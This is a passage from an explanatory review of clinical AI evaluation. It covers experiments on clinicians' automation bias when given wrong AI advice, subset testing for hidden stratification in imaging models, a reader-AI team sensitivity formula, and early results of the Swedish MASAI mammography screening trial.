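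In the example, the clinician and the AI disagree in 180 cases, and the AI is right in 140 of them. If the clinician overrides the AI in 30 of those disagreements and is right in 20, the total falls from 100 errors to 90. If the clinician chooses the 30 at random, they are right in only about 7, and the total rises to about 117. Overriding the AI reduces errors only if the clinician is right in more than half of those cases.

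## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

Overruling an AI reduces errors only if clinicians can tell when its advice is wrong. To test whether they can, investigators have given clinicians AI advice that was wrong in some cases. Some investigators made up the errors, and others used a real system's mistakes.

### Wrong advice compared with correct advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories doctors use to interpret breast images and decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that was presented as an AI's suggestion but had been chosen by the investigators. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

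| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but there were only five of them, and the 95% confidence interval around their 45.5% result runs from about 34% to 57%. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that leads to unnecessary tests.

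The fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of the right ones. No radiologist rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated 40% correctly, the gain was 40 points and the loss 20. Both calculations assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

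A trial with language models has the same limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on such models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the investigators had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

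Blinded graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received some erroneous recommendations from ChatGPT averaged 73.3%, and those who received error-free ones averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over six cases, and both groups had correct advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. If, in addition, physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT were unaffected by the errors, the difference among those who did was about 40 points.

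Qazi's trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians with the flawed version did worse than they would have done alone. If they would have scored 75% alone, the errors mostly cancelled out ChatGPT's benefit, but if they would have scored 84%, the flawed advice lowered their scores substantially. The physicians' 20 hours of training did not protect them from the errors, but this doesn't show that training is useless because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group.

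### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Other experiments also measured how clinicians performed without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three.

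Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images indicating what the model had responded to.

| | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

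The biased model made clinicians less accurate than they were on their own. Practice or tiredness could have affected accuracy on the later cases, but neither would easily explain why it rose with one model and fell with the other.

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that chance could explain. The confidence interval extends to 7.2 points, so the true benefit may be larger. The explanations showed the biased models responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This should have made the bias easy to spot, but many participants may not have known what to look for. Two-thirds were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic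 accuracy*.

Over all six AI cases, clinicians who saw the AI's predictions without explanations were about 4 points less accurate than with no AI, but only because the investigators used the biased model half the time. If the standard model's gain and the biased model's loss per case stayed the same, the AI would lower overall accuracy only if more than about 20% of patients received biased predictions. The standard model's gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.2 points, and that uncertainty alone would put this threshold anywhere from 4% to 32%.

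The clinicians in these experiments saw an incorrect suggestion, but a screening AI can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Unlike in the CAD experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, the same readers worked in both conditions, so differences in skill or caution between groups can't explain the result.

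The ten readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. This suggests that wrong prompts affected how the readers searched the image as well as how they judged what they saw. But the study had only ten readers, and the investigators had deliberately included many AI errors in the set.

A Spanish experiment produced a less alarming result. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. A second AI system listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see its suggestions in about half of the consultations, chosen at random. In the rest, the system still made suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the diagnostic AI made mistakes.

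Doctors listed up to three diagnoses per patient. The list included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the AI and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if not.

Doctors who had never seen the AI's wrong diagnosis still reached it themselves in almost four out of ten cases, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Roughly 70% of the errors that matched a visible suggestion would therefore have happened without it, as would many of the misses with CAD. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the data are compatible both with no effect and with a large one.

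Cusacovich and colleagues did not allow the doctors to look anything up in either condition, so the benefit they estimated might be smaller for doctors who have their usual reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with the product's manufacturer.

### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

Advice can shift a clinician's estimate without changing the decision, and counting wrong decisions can miss this weaker influence. Rosbach and colleagues measured both wrong decisions and shifts in estimates in an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated percentages of tumour cells. They used a real AI. Its output was highly accurate for about half of the images and had substantial errors for the rest.

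To assess automation bias, the investigators counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If an expert wrongly puts a sample above that threshold, the genetic test may miss a mutation. To assess anchoring, they measured how much weight experts gave to the AI's number, whether or not an estimate crossed the threshold.

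For example, if 30% of the cells are tumour cells, an expert who first estimates 32%, sees an AI estimate of 15% and settles on 23% shows both automation bias and anchoring. If the true figure is 60% and the expert moves from 60% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%, the AI has had about as much influence, but this counts only as anchoring because the expert's estimate is still on the correct side of the cut-off.

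In 560 estimates with AI, the experts followed it across the decision threshold 67 times. They abandoned a correct judgement in 38 of those cases and corrected a wrong one in 29. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, though chance could easily explain the difference. Yet the experts' average error fell significantly, from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, so the AI made their estimates more accurate on average without improving the decisions that depend on them.

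The experts anchored much more often than they changed their decisions. In the investigators' model of the final estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight rose to 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and fell to 0.30 when it was further away. The experts seem to have recognised some of the poor advice but could not ignore it entirely.

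These weights probably overstate the AI's influence because of regression to the mean. An expert whose first estimate was far off will tend to come closer to the truth on a second try. If the AI's prediction is close to the truth, the expert will seem to have followed it even if they ignored it. For the same reason, experts may be worse at telling good advice from bad than the two weights suggest.

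More experienced experts relied less on the AI in this study too. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, experts with over 15 years in the field scored about 0.17 lower than those with under five, after adjustment for confidence. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* similarly reports that experienced primary care doctors were less likely than medical students to defer to wrong AI advice. But Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced clinicians may also neglect correct advice.

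### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians sometimes find out what happened to their patients, so they might learn that an AI is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments on treatment rather than diagnosis, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician imagined using a new drug to treat 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

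The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and had no effect on either in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
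| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look correct. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group should have recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low sensitivity" group. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, physicians had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. Had these been real patients, about five fewer out of 30 in the "low sensitivity" group would have recovered because of the label.

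This can't explain the result of the second experiment. The physicians rated the drug about 20 points more effective in the "highly sensitive" group, even though 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or what the physician did.

Neither experiment had a group of physicians who saw no labels. People often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the physicians in the second experiment might have overrated the drug even without the AI. The labels can account only for the difference between the two groups of patients.

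Some of the apparent automation bias in these experiments may be a general tendency to accept advice, whether or not it comes from an AI. In an earlier experiment, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the team did not explicitly present as an AI's. Sánchez also cites a study in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the investigators attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

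Following the labels was also more reasonable than it looks, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and that participants probably assumed this one had been validated. But this is a better excuse for the early decisions than for the final ratings, which the physicians made after seeing 60 outcomes.

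### How realistic the errors are

The experiments differ in what they compare wrong advice with and in how they produced the errors.

| Experiment | Compared with | Source of the errors | Cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct advice | Investigators | 12 of 40, after 10 correct |
| Qazi's ChatGPT trial | Correct advice | Investigators | 3 of 6 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No advice | Deliberately biased model | 3 of 6 |
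| Cusacovich and colleagues | Hidden advice | The AI's own | Depended on the AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The same experts' earlier estimates | The AI's own | Substantial errors in about half |
| Vinas and colleagues | The opposite label | Investigators | All labels meaningless |

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than it should be in a clinic. Sánchez makes this criticism of the mammography experiment, where nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. The gap is even larger for missed cancers, since the AI in the earlier screening example failed to flag a cancer in only one woman in 2,000. False flags would be much more common, but they are the errors that screening readers get the most practice at dismissing.

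Experiments in which the AI errs often exaggerate how frequently clinicians face wrong advice, but they may understate how readily clinicians accept it. A clinician who has seen several obvious mistakes has good reason to become suspicious. A radiologist who has worked for a year with an AI that is nearly always right has less reason to check it and may miss its rare errors. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which reproduce this experience only briefly.

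The harm from wrong advice also depends on which cases the errors occur in. A real AI often fails on difficult cases, where the clinician might have failed too. The Spanish doctors, for example, reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing its advice. If investigators insert errors into cases that clinicians would usually get right, the advice can turn more correct answers into wrong ones, so these experiments may exaggerate the harm from each piece of wrong advice. But an AI can also make mistakes that no person would, and clinicians should find some of those easier to reject.

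### The laboratory effect in these experiments

All of these experiments took place outside clinical care, so the laboratory effect could have distorted their results too. Most obviously, no patient could be harmed. A physician who would re-examine a real patient before accepting a surprising diagnosis may not bother when the patient is fictitious, which would exaggerate over-reliance. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, acknowledges that a web-based test has limited ability to capture the risk in real decisions and may have changed the physicians' behavior.

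Participants also had fewer ways to check the advice than they would have at work. The pathology experts had no clinical background on the patients, and Jabbour's clinicians could not order another test or ask a colleague. Vinas and colleagues removed every source of information except the label and the outcome so that they could attribute the physicians' choices to the label. They advise caution in applying their results to real decisions.

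Scrutiny by investigators could have the opposite effect, especially since participants in an experiment about AI may expect mistakes. Clinical work can also involve more time pressure. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial published with Jabbour's study, expected time pressure to worsen errors from automation bias. The pathology experiment imitated time pressure with a ten-second countdown on each image, which is a poor substitute for a long list of waiting cases.

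*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for Qazi's trial, describes its approach as "naturalistic" and states that the findings should apply directly to clinical work. The trial let physicians choose whether to consult ChatGPT instead of showing everyone its advice, which makes its estimate of how many would look at the advice more realistic. It does not make the estimate of how much harm the advice would do more realistic, because the physicians were diagnosing written cases and the investigators had put errors into half of the recommendations.

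No one has measured which of these influences is strongest, so we can't correct the results for them. They cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Clinicians followed wrong advice when reading images, diagnosing written cases and choosing treatments, and in two of the experiments that included an unaided comparison, they were clearly less accurate with wrong advice than without AI. This is good evidence that a clinician's review does not reliably remove an AI's errors.

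How often those errors would harm patients is a separate question, and its answer depends on three quantities:

extra errors = share of cases where the AI is wrong × share of those the clinician would have got right alone × chance that the clinician then abandons the right answer.

The experiments mainly provide information about the last of these. In the eye-tracking study, readers' sensitivity to cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, so they missed about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. In Jabbour's study, accuracy with the biased model fell from 73.0% to 61.7%, a loss of about 15% of the correct answers.

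If an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers and readers at work behave like the ten readers in the eye-tracking study, they will miss about three cancers that they would have found alone. If they lose only 15% of the cancers they would otherwise have found among those 10, they will miss about one such cancer. They would also miss about one if the AI's mistakes were mostly on difficult cancers, of which readers would have found only 30% unaided. To decide whether patients are better off, we would also need to know how many of the other 90 cancers readers find only because the AI flags them.

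## Why testing an AI on subsets of cases does not reveal these effects

It would help to know before an AI is sold which cases it is likely to get wrong, because those are the cases where its advice can mislead a clinician. Subset testing can provide much of that information from stored images. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon called it a stopgap when they proposed it in 2019, because they saw no prospect of regulators requiring trials for AI like those for drugs.

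### Choosing which subsets to test

Developers cannot test every subset because there are too many. For example, the data behind a 2017 skin cancer model had labels for more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, but the model's developers reported accuracy only for a few broad groups. Even that many categories can leave out visual differences that affect the software, such as marks drawn on the skin.

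Under the proposal, professional bodies would list the distinct forms of each condition, then pick out those that an AI is likely to get wrong and that are dangerous to miss. Regulators would ask for the AI's accuracy on these few subsets. A developer whose test set had too few of these cases could collect more of them instead of thousands more cases at random.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon expect an AI to do badly on a subset that is rare in its training data, has unreliable labels or looks much like something else. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) list misleading cues, such as the chest drain that often accompanies a collapsed lung, as another cause of poor performance. They used a standard collection of everyday photographs to test the effect of rarity. When they removed three-quarters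 of the dolphins from the training data, the model's accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but its accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

An AI can also do badly on a subset without putting patients at much risk. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a model that separated normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The radiologists who supplied the labels had called only 60% of those joints abnormal, probably because the disease is so common and so rarely urgent that they often did not report it. For the same reason, the investigators think the model's weakness is unlikely to matter clinically.

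### What subset tests have found

The weaknesses of two other models could matter more.

| Cases | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs | AUC | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lungs with a chest drain | AUC | 0.94 |
| Collapsed lungs without a chest drain | AUC | 0.77 |
| All hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% |
| Severely displaced hip fractures | Sensitivity | 99.6% |
| Cervical hip fractures | Sensitivity | 91.1% |
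| Subtle hip fractures | Sensitivity | 90.0% |

The collapsed-lung model was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, and then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had one. About 80% did, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the subset with drains and 60% in the subset without.

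The hip fracture model had a high overall AUC, 0.994, but it was weaker on cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. They made up 13% of the 643 fractures but, according to these sensitivities, about 7 of the 12 that the model missed. The sensitivity for subtle fractures is less certain because it comes from 38 cases, about four of which the model missed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 96%. A developer would need about 400 subtle fractures to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 points.

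Experts can choose to test an AI only on the subgroups they think of. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes an audit of an AI that detects fractures of the upper thigh bone. The AI had done very well on images from outside the hospital that supplied its training data, but the audit found troublesome errors in patients with unusual anatomy. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) therefore recommends exploring an AI's errors as well as testing it on subgroups chosen in advance.

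Software can help find subsets that nobody has listed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple algorithm to group images that the collapsed-lung model represented in similar ways. Only 17% of the images in a group with many errors showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. The same algorithm found nothing useful in the bone and joint X-rays.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a newer method to test a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They found groups of images on which the model was less than 60% accurate, although it was about 90% accurate on most groups. Dividing patients by age, sex and other recorded attributes did not expose any group that weak. Hospitals often lack even those records, so Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, estimate attributes such as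 age and image quality from the image itself.

An AI product can also perform well across subsets of cases. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial chest X-ray AI on 2,557 examinations in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). Its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. They found no clinically significant drop in performance on images without a chest drain. They suggest that the AI depended less on drains because its developers had trained it to recognise 124 separate findings, including drains.

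Oakden-Rayner was one of the investigators, but the lead author worked for the manufacturer, and the test images came from the same sources as the training images. If the result holds elsewhere, this AI doesn't have the best-known weakness of earlier models. We still can't tell from the result whether a doctor who sees no alert will look carefully for a collapsed lung.

### Why identical scores can lead to different outcomes

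Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon acknowledge that subset testing leaves some reasons for poor results in the clinic unmeasured, and they name automation bias and the laboratory effect as two of them. Their 2020 paper also calls testing for hidden stratification "necessary, but not sufficient", but for a different reason, that some important groups of patients look alike on the images.

They don't explain why subset testing can't detect the two effects, but the reason is that a subset test compares the AI's output with the correct diagnosis, so the score depends only on the AI and the cases. Automation bias changes what clinicians decide after they see the output, and the laboratory effect changes how well they perform in different surroundings, but neither changes the output. Two hospitals can therefore have the same AI, the same kinds of patients and the same score on every subset, and still find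 different numbers of cancers.

More detailed subsets don't solve the problem. A developer could label every image with the hospital it came from and discover that the AI does badly on images from one hospital's scanners. But the developer could not tell from the scores that radiologists at another hospital had stopped checking images the AI had not flagged.

We can demonstrate this with a formula. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated a mammogram reader and a CAD system as two parts of one system, as engineers do when they estimate the reliability of a machine. They calculated the chance that the whole system would miss a cancer. Written in terms of cancers found, their formula is

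team sensitivity = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Here *a* is the AI's sensitivity, *r* is the share of cancers the reader finds among those the AI catches, and *w* is the share the reader finds among those the AI misses. A standalone test measures *a* but not *r* or *w*, because it has no reader.

Suppose an AI catches 80% of cancers. An unaided reader finds 85% of all cancers, including 88.75% of those the AI catches and 70% of those it misses. At two hospitals, readers using the AI find 95% of the cancers it catches. Readers at Hospital A search unflagged images as carefully as they would without the AI, so *w*, the share of the AI's misses that they find, stays at 70%. Readers at Hospital B take the lack of a flag as reassurance, and *w* falls to 30%.

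| | Cancers | Found by unaided reader | Found at Hospital A | Found at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catches | 80 | 71 | 76 | 76 |
| AI misses | 20 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 90 | 82 |

Hospital A finds five more cancers with the AI and Hospital B finds three fewer, but the AI's sensitivity is 80% at both. If we divided the cancers into subtle and obvious ones, or by any other feature of the image, the AI's scores on each subset would still be the same at both hospitals.

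The AI neither helps nor harms when *w* is 45%, since 76 + 20 × 0.45 = 85. Its benefit therefore disappears only after readers lose more than a third of their usual ability to find the cancers it misses. In the eye-tracking study, the ten readers' median sensitivity on such cancers was 39%, which is below that level.

Hospitals A and B could also represent the same readers in a study and at work. In the study, they might search every image carefully because they know that someone will mark their answers. If they searched less carefully at work, the study would predict that they find five more cancers per 100, but in the clinic they would find three fewer.

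The laboratory effect can also distort the standard an AI has to meet in a subset test. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon would consider an AI safe if it matched human performance overall and on each important subset, so someone has to measure human performance. Suppose radiologists find 90% of subtle fractures at work but only 80% in a reader study. If the reader study sets the standard, an AI that finds 85% would pass, although it would find fewer than the radiologists it will advise.

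Testing an AI on a subset of cases can measure how often it wrongly flags healthy people, but not how often clinicians then send those people for unnecessary tests.

### Why correcting the AI's errors may not help readers

The formula also applies within each subset, with separate values of *a*, *r* and *w*. Strigini and colleagues use this to show that the subset with the most AI errors isn't always the best one to improve. Their example uses invented but realistic figures for two kinds of cancer.

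| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| AI's sensitivity (*a*) | 93% | 59% |
| Found by reader when the AI is right (*r*) | 86% | 60% |
| Found by reader when the AI is wrong (*w*) | 82% | 10% |
| Team sensitivity | 85.7% | 39.5% |

Together, the reader and the AI find 81.1% of all cancers. Out of every 100 cancers, the AI misses about six easy ones and four difficult ones. Cutting its misses on difficult cancers to a tenth would raise the team's sensitivity to 82.9%, while doing the same for easy cancers would raise it only to 81.3%. A developer who didn't know this might work on the easy cancers, because the AI misses more of them.

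Readers find easy cancers almost as often when the AI misses them as when it catches them, so correcting the AI's errors on these cancers makes little difference. For difficult cancers, *r* is 50 percentage points higher than *w*. The developer can't learn this from the AI's subset scores, because those scores don't measure what readers do.

The calculation assumes that readers would treat the improved AI as they treated the old one, but Strigini and colleagues warn that they might not. Readers who notice that an AI has improved may check it less, which would lower *w*. But readers may not notice the improvement, since an AI rarely misses a cancer in screening.

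### Subset analysis with readers

Investigators can also divide the results of a reader study, rather than a test of the AI alone, into subsets. This can reveal effects that are hidden in an average. In the British CAD trial, for example, Povyakalo and colleagues found opposing gains and losses. They concluded that a CAD product's own sensitivity and specificity may not predict its effect on clinicians' decisions well.

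*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared how accurately five junior specialists diagnosed diseases of three levels of rarity with and without an AI. The AI appeared particularly useful for rare diseases, which the specialists found hardest to diagnose alone. They sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, but all five benefited overall.

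The most useful subset for studying automation bias is the cases the AI gets wrong. The AI's accuracy on these is zero by definition, so the subset is informative only if readers take part. Investigators also need to know how unaided readers do on the same cases. Readers at Hospital A have no automation bias, yet they find 95% of the cancers that the AI catches and 70% of those it misses. Most of this 25-point gap exists because the AI tends to miss cancers that are hard for people too.

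Real readers show the same pattern. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they did not see its output. Without an unaided group, an investigator would mistake much of this difference for automation bias.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) made the right comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For conditions where the AI's prediction was usually wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction (P < .001).

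This subset analysis did detect over-reliance. But the clinicians were reading descriptions of patients in an online survey, and the AI's predictions were wrong in half of the cases that included them. The 12-point loss therefore measures automation bias under laboratory conditions.

Investigators can't easily avoid this problem, because AI errors on diseased patients are rare in screening. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI catches 80% of the cancers, it misses one cancer per 1,000 women. To observe how readers respond to 100 cancers that the AI missed, investigators would have to follow about 100,000 women. Even then, an estimate of 70% for *w* would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points from chance alone.

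The original British trial included only about 16 CAD misses. Alberdi and colleagues assembled a follow-up set with a higher share of misses. They kept the number of correctly marked cancers and the rate of false marks close to those in the earlier sets so that readers would not notice a change in CAD's performance.

This gave them enough cases to study, but it also meant that readers who expected a reliable system were using an unreliable one. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that the readers' behaviour could be a product of the experiment. They also suspect that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect CAD to miss. If so, *w* depends partly on the AI's error rate, and investigators who raise that rate to measure *w* may change *w*.

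A study can also miss an effect when the subset is small. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect of CAD on the 15 cancers it had marked incorrectly in the original trial, although these are the cases where we would expect automation bias to do the most harm. With so few cancers, this is weak evidence that there was no effect.

Dividing a reader study into subsets can't reveal the laboratory effect, because all the results come from the laboratory and there are no clinical results to compare them with.

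### How subset scores can limit the harm

Subset scores can't reveal automation bias, but they can show the most harm that one form of it could do. When readers treat the lack of a flag as a sign that there is no cancer, the only extra cancers they can miss are those that the AI misses and they would have found themselves. In the Hospital A and B example, there are 14 such cancers out of 100. Even if readers missed all 14, they would still find 76, provided they responded to correct flags as before.

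The more sensitive the AI, the fewer cancers readers can lose in this way. If the AI caught more than about 92% of cancers and readers' other detection rates stayed the same, readers could miss every cancer the AI missed and still find more than they would alone.

The limit can be much higher in some subsets than in others. The hip fracture model missed 1.9% of all fractures, so doctors who relied too much on it when it flagged nothing could miss at most about 2 fractures in 100 as a result. Among subtle fractures, they could miss up to 10 in 100 this way. A hospital that knew this could tell its doctors to be especially careful with patients who are in pain after a fall but have no obvious fracture on the X-ray.

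Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's imaginary cancer detector shows why it matters which cancers an AI misses. The detector misses every case of an aggressive subtype that makes up 5% of cancers, and catches all the others. Doctors are usually especially alert to a dangerous subtype, so suppose that without the AI they find 90% of these cases and 85% of other cancers. With the AI, they find 95% of the other cancers but, like the readers at Hospital B, only 30% of those the AI misses.

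| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive subtype | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Other cancers | 950 | about 808 | about 903 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 853 | about 918 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 85% to 92%, so even a clinical trial might report a success if it counted only total cancers found. But doctors find 30 fewer of the most dangerous cancers. They miss these cancers because of automation bias, and hidden stratification determines which patients are affected. Testing the AI on the aggressive subtype would have revealed its weakness before any doctor used it, but not how many of the 50 cases doctors would miss.

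Subset scores can also help explain why an AI does worse in a clinic than in tests. At a threshold that gave a specificity of 50%, the collapsed-lung model detected 94% of all cases, but only 85% of those without a chest drain. In an emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet, we would expect a sensitivity close to 85%. If silent running confirmed that figure, the drop from 94% would be due to the mix of patients rather than the doctors. If the model matched its subset scores but doctors using it still found fewer collapsed lungs than expected, automation bias or a laboratory effect would be a more likely explanation.

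A developer who finds a subset of cases where the AI performs poorly can hide its output in those cases and let clinicians decide alone. This works as intended only if clinicians then behave as they would without an AI, which Jabbour and colleagues tested in their 2025 experiment. For 134 of the 259 clinicians, the software withheld all of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The investigators decided what to withhold using the correct diagnoses, which real software would not have.

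Withholding the predictions recovered part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw wrong ones. But the clinicians left a patient's condition untreated more often than they did without any AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Even so, many seem to have taken it as a sign that the patient did not need treatment, especially those who had never used AI in clinical work.

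## What trials and routine use of current systems show

If the laboratory effect and automation bias often cancel the benefit of diagnostic AI, systems that do well in tests should often show little benefit in the clinic. Researchers have now studied enough current systems in working clinics to check this, and the results range from a clear success in breast screening to no measurable benefit.

### MASAI: a benefit that survived in the clinic

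The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software, Transpara, marks suspicious areas and gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Roughly a tenth of examinations get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*. In the AI group, two radiologists read the examinations with high scores and one read the rest, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

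Earlier tests of mammography AI gave reason to expect a modest gain. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a reader study in which a commercial system raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. It also reports that AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies but only matched them when researchers compared it with the decisions radiologists had already made in screening programmes.

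The trial's results were better than that. Sánchez gives these figures from the analyses of all participants:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% less reading. This reduction in reading is about what would result from using the AI's scores to decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination. If two radiologists read a tenth of the examinations and one reads the rest, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

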